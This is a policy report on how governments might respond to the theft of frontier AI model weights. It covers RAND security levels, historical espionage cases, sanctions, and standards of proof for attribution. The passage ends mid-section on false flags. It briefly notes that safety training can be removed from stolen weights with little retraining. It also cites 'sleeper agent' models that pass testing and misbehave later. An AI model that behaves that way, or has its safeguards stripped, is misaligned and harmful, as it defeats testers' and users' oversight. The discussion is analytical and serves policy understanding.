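# How states might respond to the theft of a frontier AI model: retaliation, sabotage and escalation

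## What is a stolen frontier model, and what can its owner's government do?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A company spends heavily on data, engineering and computing power to train one, and the result is a very large file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing power can run the model. If a government learns that a rival state, or someone working for it, has copied the weights of a domestic company's model, it could publicly accuse the rival, indict the people involved, impose sanctions, restrict exports, mount a cyber operation against the copy, attack the data centres that run it, or accept the loss. The choice depends largely on what the thief took and how much use the thief can make of it.

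### Weights, and what a thief still needs

During training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers over an enormous body of data until the outputs improve. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) calls all the numbers learned this way "weights". The weights are the product of everything that went into training, so a thief who copies the file containing them avoids the expense of training the model. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

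Exfiltration, the copying of data out of a network without permission, leaves the original in place, so the owner can keep running and selling the model and may not notice the theft. But the owner loses exclusive control of the model, including control over what people do with it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but much of the effect of that training is stored in the weights, and whoever holds them can remove it with further training. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, relatively few additional training examples are enough to remove such safeguards, and the model keeps its abilities. The owner also can't recover a stolen model the way it could recover a stolen aircraft, because a state that returns the file may have kept other copies.

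RAND found that a thief needs only two more things to run the copy. One is computing power for inference (running a model after training), at an estimated 2024 cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A token is about three quarters of a word. The other is the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The architecture is a much smaller secret, known to many more employees, and a thief might work it out from the weights. In practice, the thief also needs software that spreads a large model across many chips and connects it to the tools it uses, though a capable state could write its own.

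Profiting from a stolen model is harder than running it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee doubts that a state could make money by selling access, because it would lack the chips and economies of scale to match the original developer's prices. Banerjee also expects the weights to reveal little about how the developer trained them, so the thief would have one model, frozen at the date of the theft, without the know-how to build the next. The exception is an unreleased model that the developer is using to speed up its own research. If such a model made AI research five times faster, a hypothetical figure Banerjee uses, a lagging country that stole it could leap ahead. Banerjee's piece is a short blog post that he calls hastily written, but The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also treats unreleased models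 as the main prize. The article adds that Chinese developers could get around a shortage of chips by using the stolen model to train smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Scarce computing power would therefore hold a thief back less than the size of the original model suggests.

### Theft, distillation and sabotage

"AI theft" covers several different acts, and a response that suits one may be useless against another. Theft of weights gives the thief a working model that the owner cannot switch off. Theft of training secrets, such as algorithms, code and engineers' practical knowledge, gives the thief nothing to run at first but may help with every later model. Deleting files would not undo this kind of theft, since the knowledge may already be in people's heads. A government can still restrict the chips that the thief would need to use the secrets.

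Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs. It can copy abilities without access to the weights, and it is often legitimate. Developers commonly use a large "teacher" model to train a cheaper "student", as Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of this in 2026 and counted some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, The Next Web reported. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. China had already rejected such accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A company can close the accounts of a customer who distils its model, but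 closing accounts does not stop a thief who already has the weights. Some US measures against distillation also use the word "theft", among them a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, so a headline about stolen models may refer to distillation rather than stolen weights.

Sabotage damages or disrupts a system instead of copying its contents. A foreign service with access to a developer's network might do either or both. The Cipher Brief cites research on "sleeper agent" models, which appear harmless under testing and misbehave later, and warns that China could plant such behaviour in systems meant for US infrastructure or defence. The owner's first task would then be to find and repair the damage to its own model. The victim of a theft might also use sabotage against the thief.

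### Who could steal a model, and why China might

RAND sorts operations against AI developers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers amateurs, along with more experienced hackers who attack at random. OC2 covers professionals who make a moderate effort against easy targets. OC3 covers cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than a hundred a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Each category includes all the abilities of those below it. The scale ranks operations rather than countries, so the same agency might usually work at OC4 but move to OC5 when its leaders make stealing a particular model a top priority.

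Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five categories. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach for any developer, and leading companies are still well short of it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relayed a Financial Times report from December that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that neither fully meets even that level. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against state hackers using advanced techniques, and a company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness. Weak security also complicates any response, because if a laboratory could not reliably keep out criminals or its own employees, the theft alone is little evidence that a state was behind it.

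A state needs a motive to steal a model as well as the capability. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, discussed China's motives in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), his testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 April. Until recently, he said, China had limited reasons to steal AI, but leading models had begun to offer a tactical advantage, above all in finding software flaws. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The companies also held information on thousands of software vulnerabilities that their models had found and nobody had yet fixed, which made them more attractive targets. Stolen technology could also strengthen China's own industry and weaken US firms' position in world markets.

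Lohn nevertheless called China's incentives mixed. He said US companies care above all about being first to build the most capable systems, while China competes for reach with free or cheap models that are good enough for many uses. China blocks American AI services within its borders. Washington loosened its controls on some AI chips in late 2025, but China had bought none of them by the following April, according to the US commerce secretary. Chinese leaders may fear depending on technology that a rival could cut off, or that its designers could have fitted with hidden triggers. They would have as much reason to fear triggers in a stolen model as in a purchased one. Chinese models had also tended to trail the American leaders by only about half a year, which limits what China would gain from stealing a model already on sale. But Lohn also listed Chinese actions that point the other way: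 recruiting foreign experts, smuggling chips worth billions of dollars and using American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. His testimony makes theft of an unreleased model with strong cyber abilities look plausible, and theft of an ordinary commercial model much less so.

### What "detected" can mean

A developer's first sign of a theft may be an unusual data transfer. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to monitor than copying a document, as RAND observed. But such a transfer shows only that something left the network. Investigators must still establish whether it was the weights, whether the copy was complete, and whether the thief can decrypt it.

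Evidence of theft can also come from the suspected thief's side, when an intelligence service learns that a rival holds the model or when a rival's product behaves like a copy of it. Banerjee describes a test in which the developer trains its model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret passphrase, then tries the phrase on the suspect model. This could be strong evidence, but it works only if the developer can query the copy. The developer could not do so if a state ran the model inside a closed military or intelligence network, where its use would worry a government most. Banerjee also thinks states are unlikely to release a stolen model, because exposure would be diplomatically damaging.

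Any of this evidence may arrive late. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Recent incidents at smaller AI firms show how slowly the facts can emerge even when someone is looking. The Hacker News reported in *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) that in November 2026 researchers caught attackers who had been stealing customers' prompts from three AI hosting companies for months. Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, discovered a breach on 6 October. About a month later, it published an updated notice that attributed the breach to a financially motivated criminal group and disclosed a second intrusion (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). Neither case was a reported theft of frontier weights.

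The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by anyone as of December 2025, and no confirmed theft by a state appears to have surfaced in the year since. RAND does count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. But the public record is a poor guide to how often states succeed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

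### Matching responses to aims

A government that has detected a theft could have several aims. It may want to stop the thief from running the copy at all, or from using it for certain purposes, such as military hacking. It may settle for delaying the thief, so that its own companies keep their lead for longer. It may also want to punish the thief, or to deter this thief and others from trying again. Finally, it may want to bargain, offering to lift some pressure in return for a promise not to deploy the model or for wider limits on spying.

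| Option | Aims it could serve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse the state publicly | Punish, deter, bargain | The thief keeps using the copy |
| Indict individuals | Punish, deter | The accused may never come within reach of a court |
| Sanction firms or officials | Punish, deter, bargain; delay, if the firms lose money or suppliers | A state laboratory may not depend on foreign business |
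| Restrict exports of chips and related technology | Delay, limit use, bargain | Little effect on a thief who already has enough computing power |
| Mount a cyber operation against the copy | Limit use, delay; deter, if the thief learns who did it | Nobody can be sure that no other copy survives |
| Attack the data centres | Limit use, delay, punish, deter | Grave risk of war, and the thief may hold copies elsewhere |
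| Accept the loss and build better models | None directly, though the copy loses value as newer models appear | The thief pays nothing |

These matches rest on reasoning about what a thief needs, because there is no public case of state weight theft to test them against. Export restrictions and attacks on data centres target the thief's computing power. Indictments and accusations don't affect that power, and if they have any effect, it is to make the thief less willing to steal again. Every option should be paired with better security at the laboratories, because punishing one theft while they remain vulnerable invites another.

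Some of the aims also conflict. A covert operation to corrupt the copy depends on the thief not noticing, while deterrence depends on the thief and other governments knowing that the theft had consequences. Bargaining requires pressure that the government can still apply or withdraw, so threatening to strike a data centre may give it leverage that it would lose by carrying out the strike.

Late detection narrows the choice further. In the first days after a theft, a government might still hope to stop the thief from using the model. A year later, the thief may have used it to find software flaws, train smaller models and speed up research on a successor, and destroying the stolen file would undo none of that. Limiting use would then matter much less, and the government would mainly choose among punishment, deterrence and a bargain over what happens next.

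## How have states responded to earlier thefts of secrets and data?

No government has publicly faced a rival state's theft of a frontier model, but several have discovered that a rival stole bomb designs, industrial technology, personnel files or trade secrets. Governments generally expect one another to spy for military and political purposes. The United States objects much more strongly when a state steals from foreign companies to help its own companies compete. Burke (2021) explains in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that Washington accepts hacking for national security but considers hacking for commercial gain irresponsible. A frontier model is a commercial product with military uses, so its theft could count as either kind of spying.

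### Soviet atomic espionage

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1941 while working on Britain's atomic bomb project. He continued at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, and in 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, gave sketches to the spy ring of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb, probably a year or two sooner than Soviet scientists could have managed alone.

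American codebreakers identified Fuchs at about the time of the test, eight years after he started spying. They had been decrypting wartime Soviet telegrams in a secret programme called Venona. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, of which he served nine. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953. Greenglass, who had testified against them, served nine and a half years. The telegrams also exposed Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, but prosecutors never charged him because he admitted nothing and a trial would have revealed the codebreaking.

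British and American courts punished the people they could reach, but neither government imposed a comparable penalty on the Soviet state for the theft of atomic secrets. Some Americans urged a preventive attack. President Truman instead announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, a reaction more to the Soviet atomic test than to the spying.

### The Farewell affair

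In 1970 the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, set up a directorate to collect Western science and technology, with an operating arm called Line X. A few American officials suspected an organized effort. Gus Weiss, who later served on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that the officials in charge of intelligence priorities replied that there was no evidence of a grand design. Weiss got his evidence in 1981, after about eleven years of theft, when France shared with Washington some 4,000 documents from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. They showed that Line X had obtained thousands of documents and sample products, including material on radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors, and had met at least two thirds of its collection requirements.

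The documents also listed what Line X still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply those items, altered to look genuine on arrival and fail later. By Weiss's account, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss believed the scheme would work even if a double agent exposed it, because the KGB would then distrust everything Line X had collected. Western governments also used Vetrov's list of names to expel or compromise about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed.

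Weiss devised the programme, so his verdict that it was a great success calls for some caution. But the CIA itself published his account, and some of the expulsions were public. France alone expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983.

The best-known story about the affair is much less certain. Thomas Reed, another former member of Reagan's staff, wrote in a 2004 memoir that planted software had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported the claim before the book came out. Reed said that the KGB had tried to steal control software from a Canadian supplier, and that American intelligence had altered it to raise the pressure beyond what the pipe could bear. Weiss mentions flawed turbines but no explosion. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents, retold Reed's story in *Agent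 Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) on its blog, Unredacted, but had found no government documents to support it.

Vasily Pchelintsev, who in 1982 ran the KGB office in the region where the explosion was likely to have happened, told The Moscow Times that a pipeline had exploded there that April. He blamed builders who had neither weighted the pipe down in marshy ground nor allowed for changes in temperature, and said that workers repaired the damage in a day. Pchelintsev had reason to deny an American success, but his account does specify the place and the cause. In Schneier on Security's *Story of Gus Weiss* (2020), the security writer Bruce Schneier doubted that a massive explosion had happened. Only the supply of doctored goods, not the explosion, is therefore a usable precedent for sabotaging a thief.

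The doctored goods worked because the Soviet Union kept stealing. They did not affect the thousands of documents and samples that Line X had already sent home. A government that discovers the theft of one model's weights could use the same method only if it expected the thief to steal again.

### The indictment of five Chinese officers

In May 2014 a US grand jury indicted five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). These were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The victims were five companies in the nuclear, metals and solar industries and a steelworkers' union. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage*, one officer took design specifications for power-plant piping from Westinghouse in 2010, while the company was building reactors in China and negotiating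 with a Chinese state-owned firm. In 2012 another allegedly took thousands of files from SolarWorld, including its costs and its lawyers' advice on a trade dispute with Chinese rivals. The unit also allegedly assigned an officer to build a secret database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries for a state-owned firm.

The charges covered alleged conduct from 2006 to 2014 and came four years after the Westinghouse theft and six years after a theft of emails from Alcoa. The security company Mandiant had publicly named Unit 61398 before the government did, in a February 2013 report tying the unit to years of theft from companies.

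After the US charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, China summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). The officers have never stood trial. In *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) concede that such charges embarrass the accused and stop them from travelling, but consider these effects tiny beside the billions of dollars that China gained. An indictment works better against someone who leaves China. In August 2014 the Justice Department charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman whom Canadian police had already arrested, over the theft of data on the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. He pleaded guilty in a US court in 2016.

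### The breach of the Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the US government's employment records, including background checks of people who hold security clearances. In 2015, OPM disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 20 million people. One of the breaches exposed the personnel data of 4.2 million current and former federal employees, according to NDTV. The hackers had entered the network about a year before OPM found them in April 2015. A foreign intelligence service could use such records to find people worth recruiting and to identify American spies.

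James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, publicly named China as the "leading suspect" that June. Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach* reported that he also said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and suggested that American spies would have done the same. Vice President Biden and the treasury secretary condemned cyber theft from companies that same week, according to Akin Gump's *OPM and Where The Lines Are* (2015). Their complaint did not cover the OPM files, which belonged to a government and had no obvious commercial use.

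Some officials nevertheless wanted to retaliate. They thought the breach was so large that failing to respond would encourage more, according to Clingendael's *Deterring cyber-espionage requires a more intelligent US approach*. The administration considered financial sanctions but announced none. Goldsmith (2015), in *Why The Weak And Hesitant Response to the OPM Breach?*, called such sanctions a mild answer to a breach of that scale. In January 2017 Clapper told senators that the main response had been remediation, according to C4ISRNET (2017). The government offered credit monitoring to the people affected and tightened the agency's security. The CIA reportedly also withdrew officers from the embassy in Beijing, because China could identify them by checking which embassy staff were missing from the stolen files. China denied responsibility and said in late 2015 that it had arrested criminal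 hackers for the breach.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was also preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen trade secrets. The sanctions would have overshadowed President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* recounts that Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) records Obama warning that he would watch whether actions followed the words, and that sanctions remained available. China made similar agreements with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom,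 and in November the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, adopted almost the same wording.

The agreement was not legally binding and did not cover espionage for national security. Neither president said what counted as national security espionage. Burke suggests this weakened the agreement, since Chinese leaders could regard the theft of technology with both civilian and military uses as a matter of security.

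Intrusions did fall. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on the networks of US organisations. More than 70 of the break-ins were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the drop at 90 per cent in two years. FireEye could count only the intrusions visible to it, and one sceptic told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was too small to show a trend. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

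Analysts disagree about what caused the decline. FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have caused it. The Cipher Brief concluded that the agreement locked in a trend already well under way. American pressure may still have mattered, because the decline began soon after the indictment of the five officers. But Xi was also bringing the army's hacking units under tighter central control and running an anti-corruption campaign. The campaign punished officials who used state resources for their own ends, probably including military hackers who stole for companies on the side. Segal and Laskai cite the creation of the Strategic Support Force, a new military branch for cyber operations. That happened only at the end of 2015, so it might help explain why the numbers stayed low but not why they began to fall.

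China may also have kept stealing and got better at hiding it. Segal and Laskai say spying shifted from the PLA's relatively noisy hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. If so, part of the measured fall would reflect thefts that went undetected. They also point out that Chinese attacks on other countries, especially in Southeast Asia, increased in 2015 while those on the United States declined. That looks more like a diplomatic concession to Washington than a decision to give up hacking in general. These explanations are compatible, and FireEye's counts can't distinguish between them.

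The restraint did not last. By 2018 several security companies were reporting new Chinese intrusions at American firms. The US Trade Representative accused China of continuing to steal trade secrets, though Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber diplomat, told Inside Cybersecurity that its report did not clearly show a breach of the agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and described a resurgence over the previous year, Bloomberg reported. He also said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had less to gain from keeping the agreement. At best, the threat of sanctions had reduced theft for a few years.

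### Micron and Fujian Jinhua

Employees carried out the theft from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. In 2015 and 2016 several engineers left Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary for United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, and some took confidential files with them. UMC was developing memory chips for Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese state-backed company that had no memory-chip technology of its own. Taiwanese investigators searched UMC in February 2017, within about two years of the first departure.

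On 29 October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. Three days later the Justice Department announced charges against Jinhua, UMC and three individuals. American suppliers withdrew their engineers from Jinhua's factory, UMC suspended its work on the project, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a fine of $60 million. Jinhua went to trial, and in February 2024 a judge acquitted it because prosecutors had not proved their case.

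The export restriction hurt Jinhua more than five years before the court acquitted the company. It worked quickly because Jinhua could not make chips without American equipment. However, the damage was limited to that firm, and another Chinese company, CXMT, began producing the same type of memory chip in 2019. China also had ways to retaliate. In 2018 a Chinese court temporarily barred Micron from selling some products there, in a patent case that UMC and Jinhua had brought.

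### SolarWinds and Exchange

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The agency then chose far fewer to spy on, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye, one of the victims, discovered the operation in December 2020, more than a year after the hackers had entered SolarWinds' network.

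Like the OPM breach, SolarWinds was espionage against a government, but the United States punished it openly. In April 2021 the Biden administration formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, expelled ten officials from Russia's diplomatic mission, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and restricted American banks' purchases of new Russian government debt. The administration objected to the scale of the operation, which had forced thousands of private organisations to make repairs and could have allowed disruption as well as spying. The measures also responded to other Russian conduct, including election interference, so it is unclear how many of them SolarWinds alone would have prompted. Russia responded by expelling ten American diplomats. By October Microsoft was warning that the same hackers were attacking companies that resell cloud services.

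Early in 2021 Chinese hackers exploited flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, to read organisations' mail. Microsoft disclosed the attacks on 2 March, about two months after they began. Other groups joined in, and intruders left back doors on tens of thousands of servers. In April the FBI got a court's permission to delete back doors from hundreds of privately owned computers in the United States without asking the owners first. In July the United States blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, and the European Union, NATO and several allies issued separate statements. The United States also unsealed charges against four Chinese nationals over an earlier campaign, but it imposed no sanctions for the Exchange attacks. China rejected the accusation.

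### Do states punish commercial theft more readily?

US responses in 2014 and 2015 suggest that the country treats the theft of commercial secrets differently from the theft of government data. It indicted Chinese military officers for stealing from steel companies and prepared sanctions over stolen trade secrets, but its intelligence chief expressed some admiration for the theft of 20 million government records.

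Over a longer period the pattern does not hold. SolarWinds was political espionage, but it brought sanctions and expulsions. The Farewell expulsions punished a programme that served the Soviet military as well as Soviet industry. Su Bin went to prison over the theft of data on military aircraft. In 2019 the Justice Department charged a Chinese national over the theft of data on nearly 80 million customers of the health insurer Anthem, a breach that researchers had linked to Chinese state hackers, according to Lawfare. In 2020 it charged Chinese military hackers with taking personal data from the credit agency Equifax, a response that a Brookings commentary called "hopelessly anemic". Both thefts resembled the OPM breach, except that the victims were companies. Commercial theft often went without serious punishment. By the end of 2018 the Treasury had still not used its cyber sanctions against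 China for stealing trade secrets, Goldsmith and Williams found. It had considered doing so that December, but the treasury secretary reportedly blocked the sanctions to protect trade talks.

The purpose of a theft seems to have affected how loudly the United States complained more than how severely it punished. Severity depended more on whether a court could reach the accused, whether the target of the punishment relied on American suppliers, and how much harm retaliation would do to the United States. The SolarWinds case suggests that an operation's scale can also matter. Other states have distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable theft differently. Before 2015, Beijing called the American distinction hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of US surveillance.

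The theft of model weights would be even harder to classify as military or commercial espionage. FireEye noted that some stolen data, such as navigation technology, could be equally useful for military and economic purposes, and that investigators can't classify such a theft without seeing how the thief uses the data. If China ran a stolen model only on a military network, the United States would be protesting against a kind of spying it had previously treated as acceptable. It could still call the theft commercial because the victim was a company, as it has when prosecuting individuals such as Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of taking AI secrets.

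### Did any response recover what was lost?

No victim is known to have regained exclusive control of what a rival took. The Soviet Union kept its bomb design after the spies went to prison, and China gave no sign of surrendering the OPM files. The FBI's Exchange operation cut off hackers' access to American servers but could not retrieve the emails they had already copied. Sanctions on Jinhua came closest to undoing a theft, because they kept one company from using what prosecutors said it had stolen.

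These are only the responses that became public. A US official said in 2015 that any retaliation for the OPM breach was unlikely to be announced in advance, and Defense One's *China Is the Leading Suspect in OPM Hack, US Says* (2015) noted that a retaliatory cyber attack might never become visible. The United States may have damaged Chinese systems, fed false data to Chinese hackers or copied comparable files from Beijing. Such secrets can last for many years. The CIA published Weiss's account of the doctored goods in 1996, some 14 years after the programme began, and the government kept Venona secret until 1995, 45 years after Fuchs confessed.

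## How sure must a state be of the culprit before it acts?

Attribution means deciding who carried out an operation and who is responsible for it. The certainty a government needs depends on what it plans to do. It can complain privately when it only has a suspicion, but it needs a far stronger case to put someone on trial or bomb a data centre. It also has to be clear about what it has established, because investigators may identify the hackers who copied a model's weights without learning whether a government ordered the theft.

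### From network records to an accusation

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. In their account, forensic specialists find out how the intruders got in and what they did. Analysts combine those findings with other intelligence, build a profile of the attacker and test competing explanations. Senior officials then judge who was responsible, why they did it and what response would be appropriate. Rid and Buchanan treat communicating the result as a goal in its own right, because a public accusation can lead attackers to abandon an operation, change tactics or respond.

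Thieves who stole a model's weights might leave technical traces such as login records, the route the data took out of the network and software they had used. Investigators might match these to the habits of a known hacking group, but could rarely tell from them who gave the group its orders. A government would need an informant, intercepted messages or access to the suspect's networks to find that out. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, distinguishes between identifying the machine used, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. Blocking an intrusion may require identifying only the machine, and an arrest requires identifying the person, but punishing a state requires a judgement about ultimate responsibility, which Lin considers largely legal and political.

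An investigation can also start with a suspect. Before the developer notices any loss, a spy might report that a rival's laboratory is running an American model. Investigators would then search the developer's records for a matching intrusion. Starting with a suspect saves time, but it makes it easier to read ambiguous traces as confirmation.

Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as questions about an intrusion become more political. Forensic evidence can establish how an intruder entered a network, but analysts have to form hypotheses about the motive, and more technical detail may not help them choose between those hypotheses.

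### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

American intelligence analysts express probability in a standard vocabulary, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent and "almost certain" 95 to 99 per cent. Analysts state their confidence separately, to describe how good the information and reasoning behind a judgement are. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but might have low confidence in a judgement that a particular state very likely stole a model if that judgement depended on one informant. ODNI also expects analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty and what new information would change it.

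In 2004, Congress demanded clearer statements of uncertainty after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a mistaken 2002 estimate, which had expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. According to National Intelligence University, the resulting standards required analysts to give confidence levels but did not define them, so agencies have used the terms inconsistently. The security company Sophos says that high confidence generally requires consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps and little potential for deception, while moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but lacks enough corroboration. It warns that even a high-confidence judgement may be wrong.

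### More proof for harsher responses

A state needs little proof to protest privately, since nobody outside the government will examine the evidence. Expelling diplomats is almost as easy, because a host country does not have to give its reasons. To put a company on the Entity List, US officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. They can rely on classified information that the company never sees.

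Criminal cases require stronger evidence. A grand jury must find probable cause before it indicts, and a trial court must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, on evidence that the defence can challenge. The government could cut Jinhua off from American suppliers in 2018 without meeting the trial standard, but it could not prove its criminal charges against the company in 2024. For a charge of economic espionage, such as Linwei Ding faced, prosecutors must also prove that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

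No treaty sets a standard of proof for using force in self-defence, though many international lawyers ask for clear and convincing evidence. The International Court of Justice examined the question in 2003, when it ruled on the US Navy's destruction of Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States had blamed Iran for attacks on ships, including a mine explosion that damaged an American frigate. The court called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and held that the United States had not justified its strikes.

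### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a developer's weights are stolen and analysts first put the chance that state A took them at 70 per cent, based only on ability and motive. *Honing Cyber Attribution* recommends a similar start for attacks that states delegate to hackers, narrowing the suspects to states with the capacity and incentive before looking at the attack itself. Investigators then find a tool that A's hackers have used before. They estimate an 80 per cent chance of finding such evidence if A were guilty and a 20 per cent chance if it were not.

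Imagine 1,000 thefts of this kind. A commits 700, and the tool turns up in 560 of them. Other parties commit 300, and it turns up in 60. Among the 620 cases with the tool, A is guilty in 560, or about 90 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(A | evidence) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If analysts had begun at 30 per cent, the same tool would have raised their estimate only to 63 per cent. A second piece of evidence as strong as the tool would raise the 90 per cent to 97, but only if it were independent of the first. Two reports that trace back to the same informant, for example, should be counted as one piece of evidence.

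The calculation also treats A as a single actor. Suppose the 90 per cent applies only to a hacking group in A, and analysts see an 80 per cent chance that A's leaders ordered the theft if the group carried it out. The chance that the leaders ordered it is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. In the official vocabulary, it is "very likely" that the group is guilty but only "likely" that the leaders are.

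### What a one-in-ten error allows

A government that always acted when 90 per cent sure of the culprit would accuse the wrong party about one time in ten. In a simple calculation, acting would still be worthwhile if the harm of punishing an innocent state were less than nine times the benefit of punishing a guilty one.

Private protests, closer surveillance and expulsions pass that test easily. Export restrictions probably pass too, because the government can lift them, although a wrongly listed company may lose its suppliers before it does. A public accusation does little immediate harm, but a mistaken one makes the next accusation harder to believe, and *Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that such errors can add to animosity between governments. A cyber operation against the stolen copy is riskier, since it might damage a laboratory's legitimate work if it hits the wrong network.

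A criminal court should acquit a defendant if it sees a one-in-ten chance of innocence. It would be strange to accept weaker proof for bombing a data centre. If the attacking state has the wrong culprit, it could kill people in a country that stole nothing and start a war with it, while the real thief keeps the weights. A strike at 90 per cent confidence could be worth the risk only if leaving the thief with the model threatened a disaster on the scale of war, and even then the attacker would need to be 90 per cent sure that the other state was responsible, not just hackers living there. Waiting for better evidence is often wiser, but the thief can use the model in the meantime.

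### Planted evidence

A false flag is an operation that its author disguises as someone else's. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software cut off Wi-Fi and took down the Games' website, so some spectators could not print their tickets. Researchers who examined the program, which they named Olympic Destroyer, found features that resembled the work of North Korean hackers, and others saw links to Chinese groups.

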